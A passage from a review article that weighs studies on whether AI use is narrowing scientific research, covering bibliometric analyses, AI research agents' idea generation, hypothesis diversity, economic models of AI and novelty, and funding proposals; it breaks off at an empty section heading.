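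Griffin and Evans disagree about what will happen if incentives stay as they are. Griffin thinks the outcome is still open and that tools like AlphaFold are already widening some fields, while Evans expects scientists to keep crowding onto problems with plenty of data until the rewards change. The evidence from AlphaFold partly supports both views. Biologists moved towards neglected proteins without any reform of scientific careers, but the laboratories that solve protein structures may have moved closer to what they already knew. AlphaFold was also unusually favourable to exploration because Google DeepMind released free predictions for nearly every known protein. An AI tool that works well only on the most studied problems would give scientists much less reason to leave them.

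## Whether published research has become less diverse

AlphaFold is only one tool in one field, but six broader studies, published between December 2025 and November 2026, offer evidence on whether research in general has become less diverse. Three link AI to more concentrated or less original work. The other three report more novel papers, steady diversity in some disciplines, or wider reading. The researchers compared different groups and measured different things, so these results conflict less than they appear to.

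### AI papers and the most popular topics

*When AI Meets Science* is the closest of the six to the *Nature* study in design. A team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center started with 227 million works in OpenAlex from 1960 to 2024, in 46 fields that include the social sciences and humanities. The team used a language model to pick out the sentences about methods in each abstract and classify each method as AI or not, in order to leave out papers that discuss AI without using it.

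For each field, the team calculated what share of AI papers covered the five most common topics among those papers. It did the same for papers that used other methods and for papers with no stated method, using each group's own top five topics. In most fields, the share was about 20 percentage points higher for AI papers. The gap was smaller in a few fields, such as computer science and education, but the share was still higher for AI papers.

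This result is closer to a measure of knowledge entropy than of knowledge extent. It shows that AI papers cluster together, but they could still cover every topic that other papers do. The team's entropy calculation also gave lower values for AI papers.

The team counted topics instead of measuring distances, so a few remote papers can't have produced the gap. Griffin's objection about shared vocabulary still partly applies. OpenAlex assigns topics automatically, and some topics are defined by their use of AI, such as "AI in cancer detection" and "Machine Learning in Healthcare". OpenAlex puts those two under computer science, but in any other field with such topics, AI papers on quite different diseases will share a label.

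Papers that used methods other than AI were no more concentrated than papers that mentioned no method, so naming a method in the abstract doesn't by itself make papers concentrate on fewer topics. But the papers using other methods range from drug trials to field surveys, so they can't show how concentrated papers would be if they all shared one method, as AI papers partly do.

The 20-point gap is also a raw difference. The team adjusted its comparisons of citations and retractions for year, language and type of publication, but not its comparison of topics. AI papers are mostly recent, so some of the gap could come from changes in what scientists study.

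The team also had five people with backgrounds in engineering, social science and life science label 911 abstracts. Their agreement on which methods were AI was 0.64, compared with 0.964 among the *Nature* labellers on a similar scale. The tasks differed, but the result fits the suspicion that the *Nature* labellers agreed so well partly because they had similar training.

The other check compared abstracts with full texts in nearly 350,000 articles from the journal PLOS ONE. The team's method found AI in 2.1% of abstracts and 7.6% of methods sections. The second figure may include false positives, but it suggests that Hao and colleagues missed many papers that used AI, since they also classified papers without their full texts. The true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on how varied the missed papers are.

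### Computer science since 2017

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tracked the whole field of computer science from 1990 to 2025, using 7.18 million papers. Evans is a co-author, so this is not an independent check on his earlier work.

They took the ten words from each abstract that best distinguished it from the year's other abstracts. They then counted how many papers had each word among their ten and calculated the Gini coefficient of those counts. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017 and rose to 0.33 by 2025, so papers became more concentrated on popular keywords. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, in 2017. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% that year to over 55% in 2025.

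Lu and colleagues calculated each year's coefficient from all of that year's papers, and the number of papers can affect such a measure. But the coefficient barely changed for 27 years while the field grew, so growth alone probably does not explain the rise after 2017.

Their evidence that researchers moved into AI is weaker than it sounds. They labelled each author every year as working mainly in AI, systems or theory, and found that 53.81% of the 918,862 changes of label were to AI. An author who publishes in both AI and systems may switch back and forth between labels as the mix of their papers changes, and half of those switches will be to AI even though the author hasn't changed fields. AI did gain more authors than it lost every year, and its growing share of papers is better evidence of the shift.

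The team's larger claim is that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas the next one needs. To test it, they treated every noun in the abstracts as an idea. New nouns surged after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the deep-learning boom, and again after the transformer. After each surge, the number of nouns in active use fell below the level the team's growth curve predicted, and it fell further below that level the second time.

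They see early signs of a third fall after the arrival of LLMs, but acknowledge that the period is too short for a firm conclusion. The most recent counts may also be too low. A noun counts for a given year only if at least ten papers use it in both that year and the next, and the data come from a December 2025 snapshot that may have been missing some recent papers.

Lu and colleagues report the same cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold and after cryo-electron microscopy, a technique for imaging frozen molecules. Cryo-electron microscopy is not an AI method, so if it set off the same cycle, crowding may follow any very successful advance, and AI may simply be the largest recent one.

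This evidence has limited bearing on the debate over the *Nature* study, which excluded computer science. Many computer scientists have made AI their subject, so their field's convergence doesn't show what happens when other scientists use AI as a tool.

### Similar wording and similar ideas

LLMs might also make research more alike by helping scientists write. In August 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a study of applications to two major US research funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), the researchers examined 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025. They found that LLM use had risen sharply since 2023 and had led to more generic ideas, which often repeated earlier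 projects.

A grant can determine what a laboratory works on for years, so if proposals become more alike, published papers may later do the same. Funders may also be encouraging the trend. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, cite evidence that AI-assisted proposals to the NIH are less distinctive than others but more likely to win funding.

The headline in Times Higher Education says LLMs reduce originality. But applicants who use LLMs may differ from those who don't, for example in experience or available time, and those differences could also affect how original their proposals are. An LLM can also make two different projects sound alike by describing both in the same stock phrases.

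The same difficulty affects *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026), which measured how much of a published paper's text resembles recent work. For each year from 2015 to 2025, it took 300 papers from each of eight fields and compared each set with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years. Keeping these numbers fixed was a good precaution, because otherwise each passage would have more chances to match an earlier one as the literature grew.

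They counted two passages as a match if a language model placed them close together in meaning and they shared at least six distinctive terms. They excluded passages with five identical words in a row to avoid counting copied text. From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text matched earlier work. By 2025 the average was 1.34%, about three times as much, and a quarter of papers had at least one match.

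The rise began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots probably didn't start it, although they may have sped it up. Doron-Arad and Mossel say their study does not establish the main cause.

They also looked for repeated ideas, but only among passages that already had similar wording. The number of matching pairs that an LLM judged to make essentially the same scientific point rose from about 26 a year in 2015–2020 to 92 a year in 2021–2025. This search would have missed two scientists making the same point in different words, but might have found them if an LLM had given their papers similar phrasing. More similar writing could therefore have produced much of the increase, even if scientists repeated one another's ideas no more than before.

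### How novel papers can resemble one another

Ding and colleagues reached a much more favourable view of AI. They compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not, all published between 2004 and 2024. To measure a paper's novelty, they looked for unusual combinations of journals in its reference list and checked whether it introduced a phrase that at least one later paper used.

After adjustment for year, field, team size and other differences, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be among the top 10% of their field for unusual combinations and 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. Before adjustment, they were slightly less likely to introduce a new phrase (20.6%, against 22.4% for other papers), so that result depends on the statistical model. Adjusting for year makes sense because AI papers tend to be recent, so later papers have had less time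 to reuse their phrases.

The results also varied with how scientists used AI. The team separated papers that applied an existing AI model, papers that adapted a model to a particular problem, and papers that developed new AI methods. The figures below show how many percentage points more likely each type was than non-AI papers to count as novel:

| How the paper used AI | Unusual combinations | New phrases |
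|---|---|---|
| Applied an existing model | 19.1 | 2.3 |
| Adapted a model | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Developed new methods | 10.3 | 7.3 |

Ding and colleagues warn that the largest of these figures may be partly, or even largely, mechanical. A biologist who applies an image-recognition model to cells will cite both computer-vision and biology journals, and that combination counts as unusual whether or not the biologist has learned anything new about cells. The higher rate of new phrases in papers that adapted a model is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the reference list. But crowding could also contribute to that rate, since someone is more likely to reuse a new phrase if many people work on the topic.

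Even if individual AI papers are more novel, they can be less diverse as a group. Suppose ten teams each apply the same image-recognition model to a different type of cell. Each paper combines computer vision with cell biology, so each may count as novel compared with science as a whole. But the ten papers are very similar. Ding and colleagues scored papers one at a time and didn't measure how much the papers overlap, so their results are compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found.

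### Whole disciplines over time

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* is a New Jersey Institute of Technology study of five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. The team used the full texts of 2.5 million papers, taking those in physics, mathematics and computer science from arXiv, an online collection of preprints, and those in the health and life sciences from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

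The team represented each paper by the scientific terms in it and how often each occurs. It then drew 100,000 random pairs of papers from each year and discipline and calculated the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the papers in a pair. This distance is 0 when two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 when they have no terms in common.

In physics and mathematics, the average barely changed. In computer science, it fell at a nearly constant rate from 2015, then slightly more slowly after 2022. Lu and colleagues also found computer science converging, but only from 2017. Both dates are well before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't have started the trend. The New Jersey team attributes the trend to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

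The scale makes these changes look smaller than they are. Suppose two papers have the same number of terms, use each term equally often, and share a fraction s of them. The distance between them is then

distance = √(1 − s)

Random pairs of papers have little in common, so typical distances are close to 1. A distance of 0.98 means the papers share about 4% of their terms, and a distance of 0.964 means they share about 7%. The average in computer science fell by only 0.016 over the decade, but if it started at 0.98, the overlap between papers would have grown by more than three-quarters.

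In the health and life sciences, diversity initially seemed to fall much faster after 2022. The team found that much of this came from standard statements about licences, competing interests, data access and each author's contribution. As more journals required these statements, papers on unrelated subjects came to share more text. When the team removed 105 common phrases, most of the decline disappeared.

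This is a useful warning for anyone who measures diversity from full texts, but the filter may have removed too much. Its list includes "datasets", "statistical analysis" and "study design" as well as "creative commons" and "conflict of interest". If biomedical scientists were using more similar methods, some of the evidence would be in phrases like the first three. The team acknowledges that some wording it associates with standard statements also occurs in research text, but it uses this to explain the small decline that remained.

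That remaining decline leaves the question open for medicine. In one analysis of the health sciences, the evidence favoured a faster fall in average distance after 2022 by about 7 to 1. Without the data for 2025, it slightly favoured no acceleration. By 2025, the average distance was only 0.0014 below its earlier trend, which in the simple case above would raise the overlap from 4.0% to 4.2%. The results for the life sciences were inconclusive. There are only three years of data since 2022, so another year or two could change the results in either discipline.

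The method is also unlikely to detect convergence within a small group. *When AI Meets Science* reports that 3.8% of health-science papers with a stated method used AI in 2024. At that rate, both papers would use AI in only about 144 of the 100,000 random pairs (0.038² = 0.14%). Even if those papers became much more alike, the average would hardly move. The flat lines are therefore better evidence about LLMs as writing aids, which far more scientists use, than about AI as a research method.

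### What LLM users read and cite

Research could also become more alike if scientists read less widely. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose productivity results Renault and colleagues criticised, tested whether LLMs steer scientists towards famous papers. The study used about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. It compared each LLM user's references before and after the detector first flagged one of their abstracts, with non-users as a control group.

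Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists were 11.9% more likely to cite books after they started using LLMs. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.34% fewer citations on the team's measure. The team concludes that LLMs direct scientists to a more diverse body of knowledge.

The team also ran a second test that did not require detecting LLM use. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The team used records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv to compare readers who arrived from Bing with readers who arrived from Google. After the launch, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often than the comparison predicted. They also chose papers that were less cited and about two months newer. Because Microsoft chose the launch date, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of authors. But the chatbot may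 also have attracted new kinds of readers to Bing, which could account for some of the change.

The results are evidence against the fear that LLMs will send everyone to the same classics. But they don't show that scientists as a group are reading more widely, because LLMs may recommend the same obscure papers to thousands of people. To rule this out, Kusumegi and colleagues would have had to measure the overlap between different scientists' references. Newer references don't clearly indicate broader reading either. In his 2008 study of online journals, Evans found that scientists cited newer papers but fewer different ones.

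The data also end in June 2024, before there were AI tools that search the literature at length and write reports on it. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems could strengthen, change or reverse the effects they found.

### How the studies compare

The table includes the *Nature* study and *More of the same?* alongside the six main studies.

| Study | What it compared | Role of AI | Measure | Result |
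|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI papers with others in six natural sciences | Research method | Distance to the farthest paper | 4.63% smaller for AI papers |
| *When AI Meets Science* | AI papers with others in 46 fields | Research method | Share of papers in the top five topics | About 20 points higher for AI papers in most fields |
| Lu and colleagues | Computer science over time | Mainly the subject of research | Inequality between keywords | Gini coefficient up from 0.26 to 0.33 after 2017 |
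| PNAS study, reported by Times Higher Education | US grant proposals and awards, 2021–2025 | Writing aid | Originality of proposals | Less original with LLMs |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | Papers in eight fields over time | Not measured | Share of text resembling recent papers | Up from 0.43% to 1.34% |
| Ding and colleagues | AI papers with others in all fields | Research method | Unusual references and new phrases | AI papers 16.1 and 5.0 points more likely to be novel |
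| *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* | Five disciplines over time | LLMs, without identifying users | Average distance between papers' terms | Flat in physics and mathematics, falling in computer science, uncertain in medicine |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | LLM users with non-users, before and after adoption | Writing and search aid | Type, age and citations of works cited | More books, newer and less-cited works |

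These studies define AI use so differently that a scientist can count as an AI user in one but not in another. A chemist who trains a neural network and writes the paper unaided is a user in *When AI Meets Science* but not for Kusumegi and colleagues. The reverse is true of a sociologist who conducts interviews and drafts the abstract with ChatGPT. Evidence that one of them reads more widely doesn't refute evidence that the other works on crowded topics.

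It matters just as much whether a study compared groups or followed a whole discipline, because a large gap between groups has little effect on the whole while few papers use AI. If 3.8% of papers use AI, a 20-point gap can raise the top five topics' share of all papers by at most

0.038 × 20 = 0.76 percentage points

The increase would reach even that level only if the most common topics in AI papers were also the most common in other papers. In neuroscience, where *When AI Meets Science* found AI in 10% of papers in 2024, the limit would be 2 points. These limits will rise as AI spreads, unless AI papers also become more varied.

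Only *When AI Meets Science* tests the *Nature* study's central finding with the same kind of comparison, and it supports that finding. The two teams defined AI and measured breadth differently, so their agreement strengthens the evidence for narrowing, though less than if they hadn't both relied on abstracts from OpenAlex. Ding and colleagues compared similar groups but studied the novelty of individual papers, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the narrowing.

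The *Nature* team's stronger claim, that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study, has much less support. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* comes closest to testing it, because it tracks topics across whole disciplines over time, including physics and the health and life sciences. It found no general decline in topic diversity outside computer science, though it could have missed a small decline caused by the use of AI as a research method. The clearest decline is in computer science, where researchers have converged on AI as a subject.

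## Whether AI systems that do research favour popular problems

In almost all the research described so far, people chose the questions and used AI to help answer them or write up the results. AI research agents can read the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments on a computer and draft papers, so they could also influence which questions scientists study. Yong Li hopes that creative agents will widen science again, but agents that repeat popular ideas would make the crowding worse.

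The *Nature* study can't settle which is more likely, because most of the AI that Hao and colleagues counted was machine learning that analysed data for scientists who had already picked a subject. They explain the narrowing by suggesting that scientists take AI to subjects with plenty of data. That may not apply to agents, which can propose a hypothesis about a rare disease without a large dataset on it. But agents run on LLMs, which learn from published text, so they could still favour well-studied subjects because more has been written about them.

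### Ideas from research agents

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas from AI systems in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology, and compared them with human papers. They sorted the literature into 155 research areas. In each run, the system received the titles and abstracts of five related papers from one area, published between 2020 and 2025, and had to propose a new idea.

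Tang and Yang used five set-ups. In the simplest, an LLM answered a single prompt. The other four were agent frameworks that could search for more papers, though only for papers that already existed when the starting papers came out:

- AI Scientist criticises and revises its idea over five rounds.
- ResearchAgent works out a problem, then a method, then an experiment.
- Agent Laboratory stages a conversation between a simulated postdoc and a simulated PhD student.
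- Co-Scientist generates several hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament.

All five prompts included a request for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's required ideas "unlike anything seen before". Tang and Yang ran each set-up with five LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Hermes 4 14B and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba.

To measure breadth, they turned each idea into an embedding and calculated

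breadth = average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs of ideas in an area

where θ is the angle between two embeddings. Two ideas that point in the same direction score 0, and two at right angles score 1. Unlike knowledge extent, this average doesn't depend on a single remote item.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Human papers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth within an area | 0.554 | 0.599 | The starting papers |
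| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing at least one of them |
| Share of next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing at least one of them |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers citing at least one of them |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. They were narrower with every framework and model, and in every field except mathematics.

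The other comparisons are less fair. An agent received five closely related papers and a prompt that told it to build on them. A human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited even one of the five, perhaps for a minor point in a study of something else. Human papers would therefore probably have ended up further from the five on average, even if agents did not tend to stay closer to existing work than humans do. The citation comparison is weaker still, because AI ideas have no citations. Tang and Yang gave each idea the average score of the 20 human papers nearest to it, while the human papers kept their own scores. When they tested this method on human papers, the neighbours' average had a correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's own score.

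On this evidence, agents produce a narrow range of ideas but don't seem to favour popular problems. The keywords in the third row are the top 10% in each field by frequency, so they represent its most popular subjects, and AI ideas covered fewer of them than human papers did. A narrower set of ideas will also contain fewer different keywords, which explains part of the gap. The AI ideas also lay in less-cited parts of the literature. An agent that favoured popular subjects should have scored higher on both measures. The agents had little chance to choose a popular area over a neglected one, though, because Tang and Yang took the same number of starting papers from each area they sampled.

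The agents mostly kept the question and changed the method. Only 10.5% of their ideas had a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. In one example, the starting papers were about how neural networks can link distant points in a graph. The agents' five set-ups produced PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN, all new combinations of techniques for the same problem. Tang and Yang don't give the equivalent figure for human papers, many of which also apply a new method to an old question. The 10.5% still amounts to about 23,000 of the 219,655 ideas, although a question missing from five papers may be common elsewhere in the literature.

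The prompts may account for some of the narrowness. Agent Laboratory's prompts call for a list of the machine-learning models the plan will use, whatever the field, and AI Scientist's call for "precise algorithmic changes". Ideas about forests and ideas about proteins will look more alike if both have to include an algorithm. Griffin made a similar argument about AI papers in the *Nature* study. These two frameworks had low breadth (0.541 and 0.548), but the single prompt, which had no such requirement, was about as narrow (0.546), and the broadest framework, ResearchAgent, reached only 0.570.

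### Hypotheses that scientists rated

A University of Chicago team that includes Evans asked scientists to judge AI's suggestions. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 LLMs each puzzle and some background, but not the authors' own hypotheses, and asked each model to propose as many hypotheses as the authors had. They then invited 112,101 scientists to rate five of the AI hypotheses for their own paper. About 6% (6,749) took part and supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

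Nineteen of the models were chat models, which answer straight away, and their hypotheses were very similar. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their hypotheses varied more, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between them and the human authors' hypotheses. This is good evidence that LLMs don't inevitably converge. However, each puzzle had only one team of human authors, so the comparison can't show whether ten laboratories would think of more hypotheses than ten runs of the same model.

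The ratings suggest how varied suggestions could still lead to narrow research. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than about whether it was new. An extra point for probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness, against 0.12 for an extra point of novelty. Suppose a scientist gives a safe hypothesis 7 for probability and 4 for novelty, and gives a bold one the reverse. If they are otherwise equal, the safe one comes out ahead by

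3 × 0.31 − 3 × 0.12 = 0.57 points

Bao and colleagues suggest that AI-based research could be narrow, even though reasoning models produce diverse ideas, because scientists narrow the range when they choose which ideas to pursue. But the scientists in the study were stating intentions rather than starting projects, and they knew that the hypotheses came from AI.

Agents that choose among their own ideas may not do better. Bao and colleagues asked three LLMs to rate the same hypotheses, and their scores correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 at most. The LLMs rated nearly everything moderately good and seldom rejected a weak idea. Two of them also rated the authors' hypotheses, and both scored the AI hypotheses as more novel (6.67 against 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). Co-Scientist and similar systems rely on LLMs to rank ideas, so an original idea could easily go unnoticed. The team had more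 success with a small model trained on the scientists' ratings, but an agent guided by that model would inherit the scientists' current tastes.

Bao and colleagues put the most emphasis on their finding that the models rarely proposed null hypotheses. A null hypothesis predicts that something has no effect, for example that a drug doesn't reduce the risk of a disease when most researchers expect it to. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. If nobody asks whether a popular idea is wrong, scientists may go on working on it for years.

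The team looked for the same pattern in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release. In medicine, the average distance of papers from the centre of the field also grew briefly and then shrank. This fits the uncertain signs of convergence the New Jersey team found there.

Missing null hypotheses probably did not cause much of the first change. About a quarter of the abstracts contained a null statement, but fewer than one in a hundred of the preprints proposed a null hypothesis, so most null statements probably report results. If the two sets of papers are comparable, the share of abstracts with a null statement would fall by less than one percentage point even if null hypotheses disappeared completely. Another possibility, which Bao and colleagues mention, is that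 AI steers researchers towards questions with a lot of data, where large samples make a null result less likely. They did not identify which papers had used LLMs, and they call their analysis descriptive.

### Newer models

The models tested in both studies have successors. Bao and colleagues' panel included OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Meta's Llama 3.1, xAI's Grok-3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in Tang and Yang's study, but because of its cost they used it for only 2,400 of their 232,800 runs. Neither team tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which had been released by November 2026. Epoch AI (2026) rated the two about equal in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

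Stronger models are not necessarily broader. Reasoning helped in Bao and colleagues' study, but GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of Tang and Yang's five models, at 0.518.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested 12 models, mostly newer than Bao's, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. For each of 102 papers in materials science and biology, they gave each model the full text and asked it ten times for a new hypothesis that would extend the paper. They then estimated how many distinct hypotheses each set of ten contained. For the materials papers, ten answers from one model contained 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten answers from ten different models contained 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Using ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct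 hypothesis in either field.

Bisht and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and ten biologists asked to extend the same paper might also propose many of the same ideas. They also ran many of the models on a low reasoning setting, which may have made the answers less varied if reasoning broadens the range of ideas. Still, the models came from four competing companies, so using models from several companies doesn't seem to do much to prevent similar answers.

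### Training for variety

Developers may be able to train models to produce more varied output. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained two small Qwen3 models to write research proposals. "Night science" means the loose, intuitive side of discovery, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses.

At each step, their agent chooses an action and how adventurously to carry it out. It can search the literature, stage a debate between experts or overturn an assumption. A cautious search stays on the proposal's subject, while an adventurous one looks in distant fields. During training, another LLM scored the finished proposals for novelty, feasibility and relevance, and the agent learned which sequences of choices led to better scores.

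Kargupta and colleagues tested the agent on the titles of 491 US government research grants in computing, engineering and mathematics. They sorted the agent's proposals into seven types of research idea and calculated how many types a model effectively used, a number that is lower if most proposals fall into a few types. The smaller model's number rose from 5.2 before training to 6.6 after. A version that learned only when to make its output more random reached 5.5, so randomness alone doesn't explain the gain.

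Individual proposals also improved. An LLM judge compared each with a reference proposal reconstructed from the funded project. The small model's proposals won 2.5% of the comparisons for originality before training and 56.3% afterwards. For predicted citations, their share of wins rose from 0.5% to 29.9%. When the team also rewarded the agent for its intermediate steps, the share of wins for originality rose further, to 61.6%, but the number of types fell to 6.0, so training an agent to write more original proposals evidently does not ensure a more varied set.

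These results contradict the view that LLMs are limited to conventional ideas. But the seven types describe the kind of idea in a proposal, so a hundred proposals on the same subject could cover all seven. The agent also didn't choose the subjects, because each run started from the title of a grant that a human scientist had won.

In the other experiments, people also gave the AI a starting point. Tang and Yang supplied five papers, Bao and colleagues a puzzle, and Bisht and colleagues a paper to extend. These experiments tested how widely AI ranges around that starting point, not what an agent would study if it could pick any problem in science.

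### Economic models of AI and novelty

Two groups of economists have used mathematical models to study how more capable AI would change the choice between novel and incremental research. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) represents questions as points on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. In the model, AI can work out answers between two known results but not beyond them. If researchers know what a drug does at 10 mg and at 50 mg, AI can predict the effect of 30 mg but not of 100 mg. The AI users in this model are decision-makers who apply scientific knowledge. Scientists choose which new question to answer, and their reward depends on how much the answer improves those decisions.

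A simplified version, which leaves out the costs and risks of research, shows how the model works. Suppose a scientist answers a question at distance d beyond the last known result. This creates a gap of length d that decision-makers can partly fill by guessing from the results at each end. Guesses are less reliable in a wider gap, and with Gans's formula for uncertainty (and his precision parameter set to 1) the gap is worth

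d − d²/6

Without AI, the best distance is 3, which is worth 3 − 9/6 = 1.5. If AI can span the whole gap, every answer in it is exact and the gap is worth d. The scientist's best choice then depends on the widest gap that AI can span:

| Widest gap AI can span | Value of matching it | Value of ignoring AI | Best distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3, as before |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2, less novel |
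| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4, more novel |

Scientists ignore weak AI. With moderate AI, they choose less ambitious questions so that the AI can fill in the rest, which Gans calls "working to the AI". Only very capable AI makes them more ambitious than they were without it. Gans regards the choice of less ambitious questions with moderate AI as efficient, since decision-makers get better answers.

An agent that does research is closer to AI that scientists use themselves, which Gans discusses in another version of the paper's abstract. He concludes there that this AI encourages scientists to consolidate established areas because it makes work in those areas easier.

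Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, get almost the opposite order. In their model, companies innovate by combining existing ideas. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. AI helps most with these distant combinations, so companies at first try more of them as AI takes over more research tasks. But competitors have the same AI, so new products replace old ones faster and a company has less time to profit from a risky success. Under certain conditions, once AI does enough of the work, companies return to safer combinations.

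The models differ because Bazzichi and colleagues focus on competition, while Gans's basic model has a single representative scientist. University scientists don't usually depend on a temporary monopoly, but they fear that someone else will publish first, so a similar effect is plausible in science. Bazzichi and colleagues also point to a drawback of novelty in Gans's second model, *Growth in AI Knowledge*, where very capable AI can slow economic growth by encouraging discoveries that are too far apart.

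In both models, the effect reverses as AI improves, so they are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that future AI will have the same effect as today's. They are not evidence about what AI has done. Gans's assumption that AI can only fill in between known results is also hard to reconcile with what OpenAI released in October 2026.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the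 proof is checked in Lean*).

The model made progress on about 9% of the problems (372 of 4,000). Few mathematicians can risk a year on an obscure problem, but a model that gets one prompt per problem can try obscure ones as easily as famous ones. The incentives that Evans blames for crowding, such as the need for publications and promotions, affect the people who choose the model's problems but not the model itself.

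AI could do a lot for neglected problems if the people who choose the problems use a long list, but it will add to the crowding if they choose only famous ones because a famous proof brings more attention. To find out which happened here, one could count the earlier papers on each of the 4,000 problems and compare the 372 with the rest. The model may well have done best on problems that few people had tried, because mathematicians have probably solved most of the easier popular ones already.

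Somebody had to think of each problem on the list and consider it worth writing down, so the release is evidence that AI can answer questions people have posed, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can pose good ones. Tang and Yang found something similar in mathematics. Their agents' ideas were about as spread out as human papers, but nearly all of the ideas kept a question from the starting papers. Answering and posing questions aren't entirely separate, since work on an old problem often leads to new ones, and a long proof may require the model to invent smaller questions along the way.

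Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof checker can check a system's work within seconds, and they don't dispute that AI can work autonomously in fields like this. In materials science, making a new compound can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the result. They also have to set the goal. A generative model can propose battery materials with high conductivity, but people decide whether conductivity matters more than stability or ease of manufacture.

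If AI can work alone because its results can be checked quickly, it may no longer favour the subjects with the most data. Mathematics rarely needs large datasets, and a solution to a problem neglected for fifty years is as easy to check as a solution to a popular one. Neglected questions with checkable answers could then get more attention than ever, while those that need years of fieldwork or laboratory work would still have to wait for human researchers.

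## Proposals to balance scientists' incentives with the diversity of research

Most proposals would change either what scientists use AI for or what universities and funders reward. Hao and colleagues focus on how scientists use AI, although Evans blames incentives for much of the crowding. Other writers think better tools will achieve little until the rewards change.

### AI that gathers new data

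Hao and colleagues end their paper by calling for AI that extends scientists' "sensory and experimental capacity" as well as their powers of analysis. They argue that major discoveries have come mostly from new views of nature, and less from better analysis of existing data. An AI system might, for example, steer a microscope towards structures nobody has described.

This remedy depends on instrument builders and their funders. A laboratory that spends three years building an instrument publishes less in the meantime, so the current rewards discourage such work. Some public money does go to new data. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), a project led by the University of California San Diego will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI models can train on it. It is one of 12 US projects that share $159 million,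 an average of about $13 million each.

Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold shifted basic research towards proteins with no known structure, which is the best evidence that new information can redirect research. But AlphaFold made its predictions from existing data, so the finding doesn't show that AI-guided instruments would have the same effect. Scarce data also explains only part of the narrowing.

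*AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery* proposes that funders set aside a fixed percentage of every grant to make data easier to find and reuse. At 5%, a field with $200 million in grants would get $10 million for its data, and a field with $2 million would get $100,000. Data would improve everywhere, but the neglected field would stay just as far behind. To get more data in more fields, as Lin hopes, funders would need to direct money to the fields that have little data.

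### AI tuned to surprise

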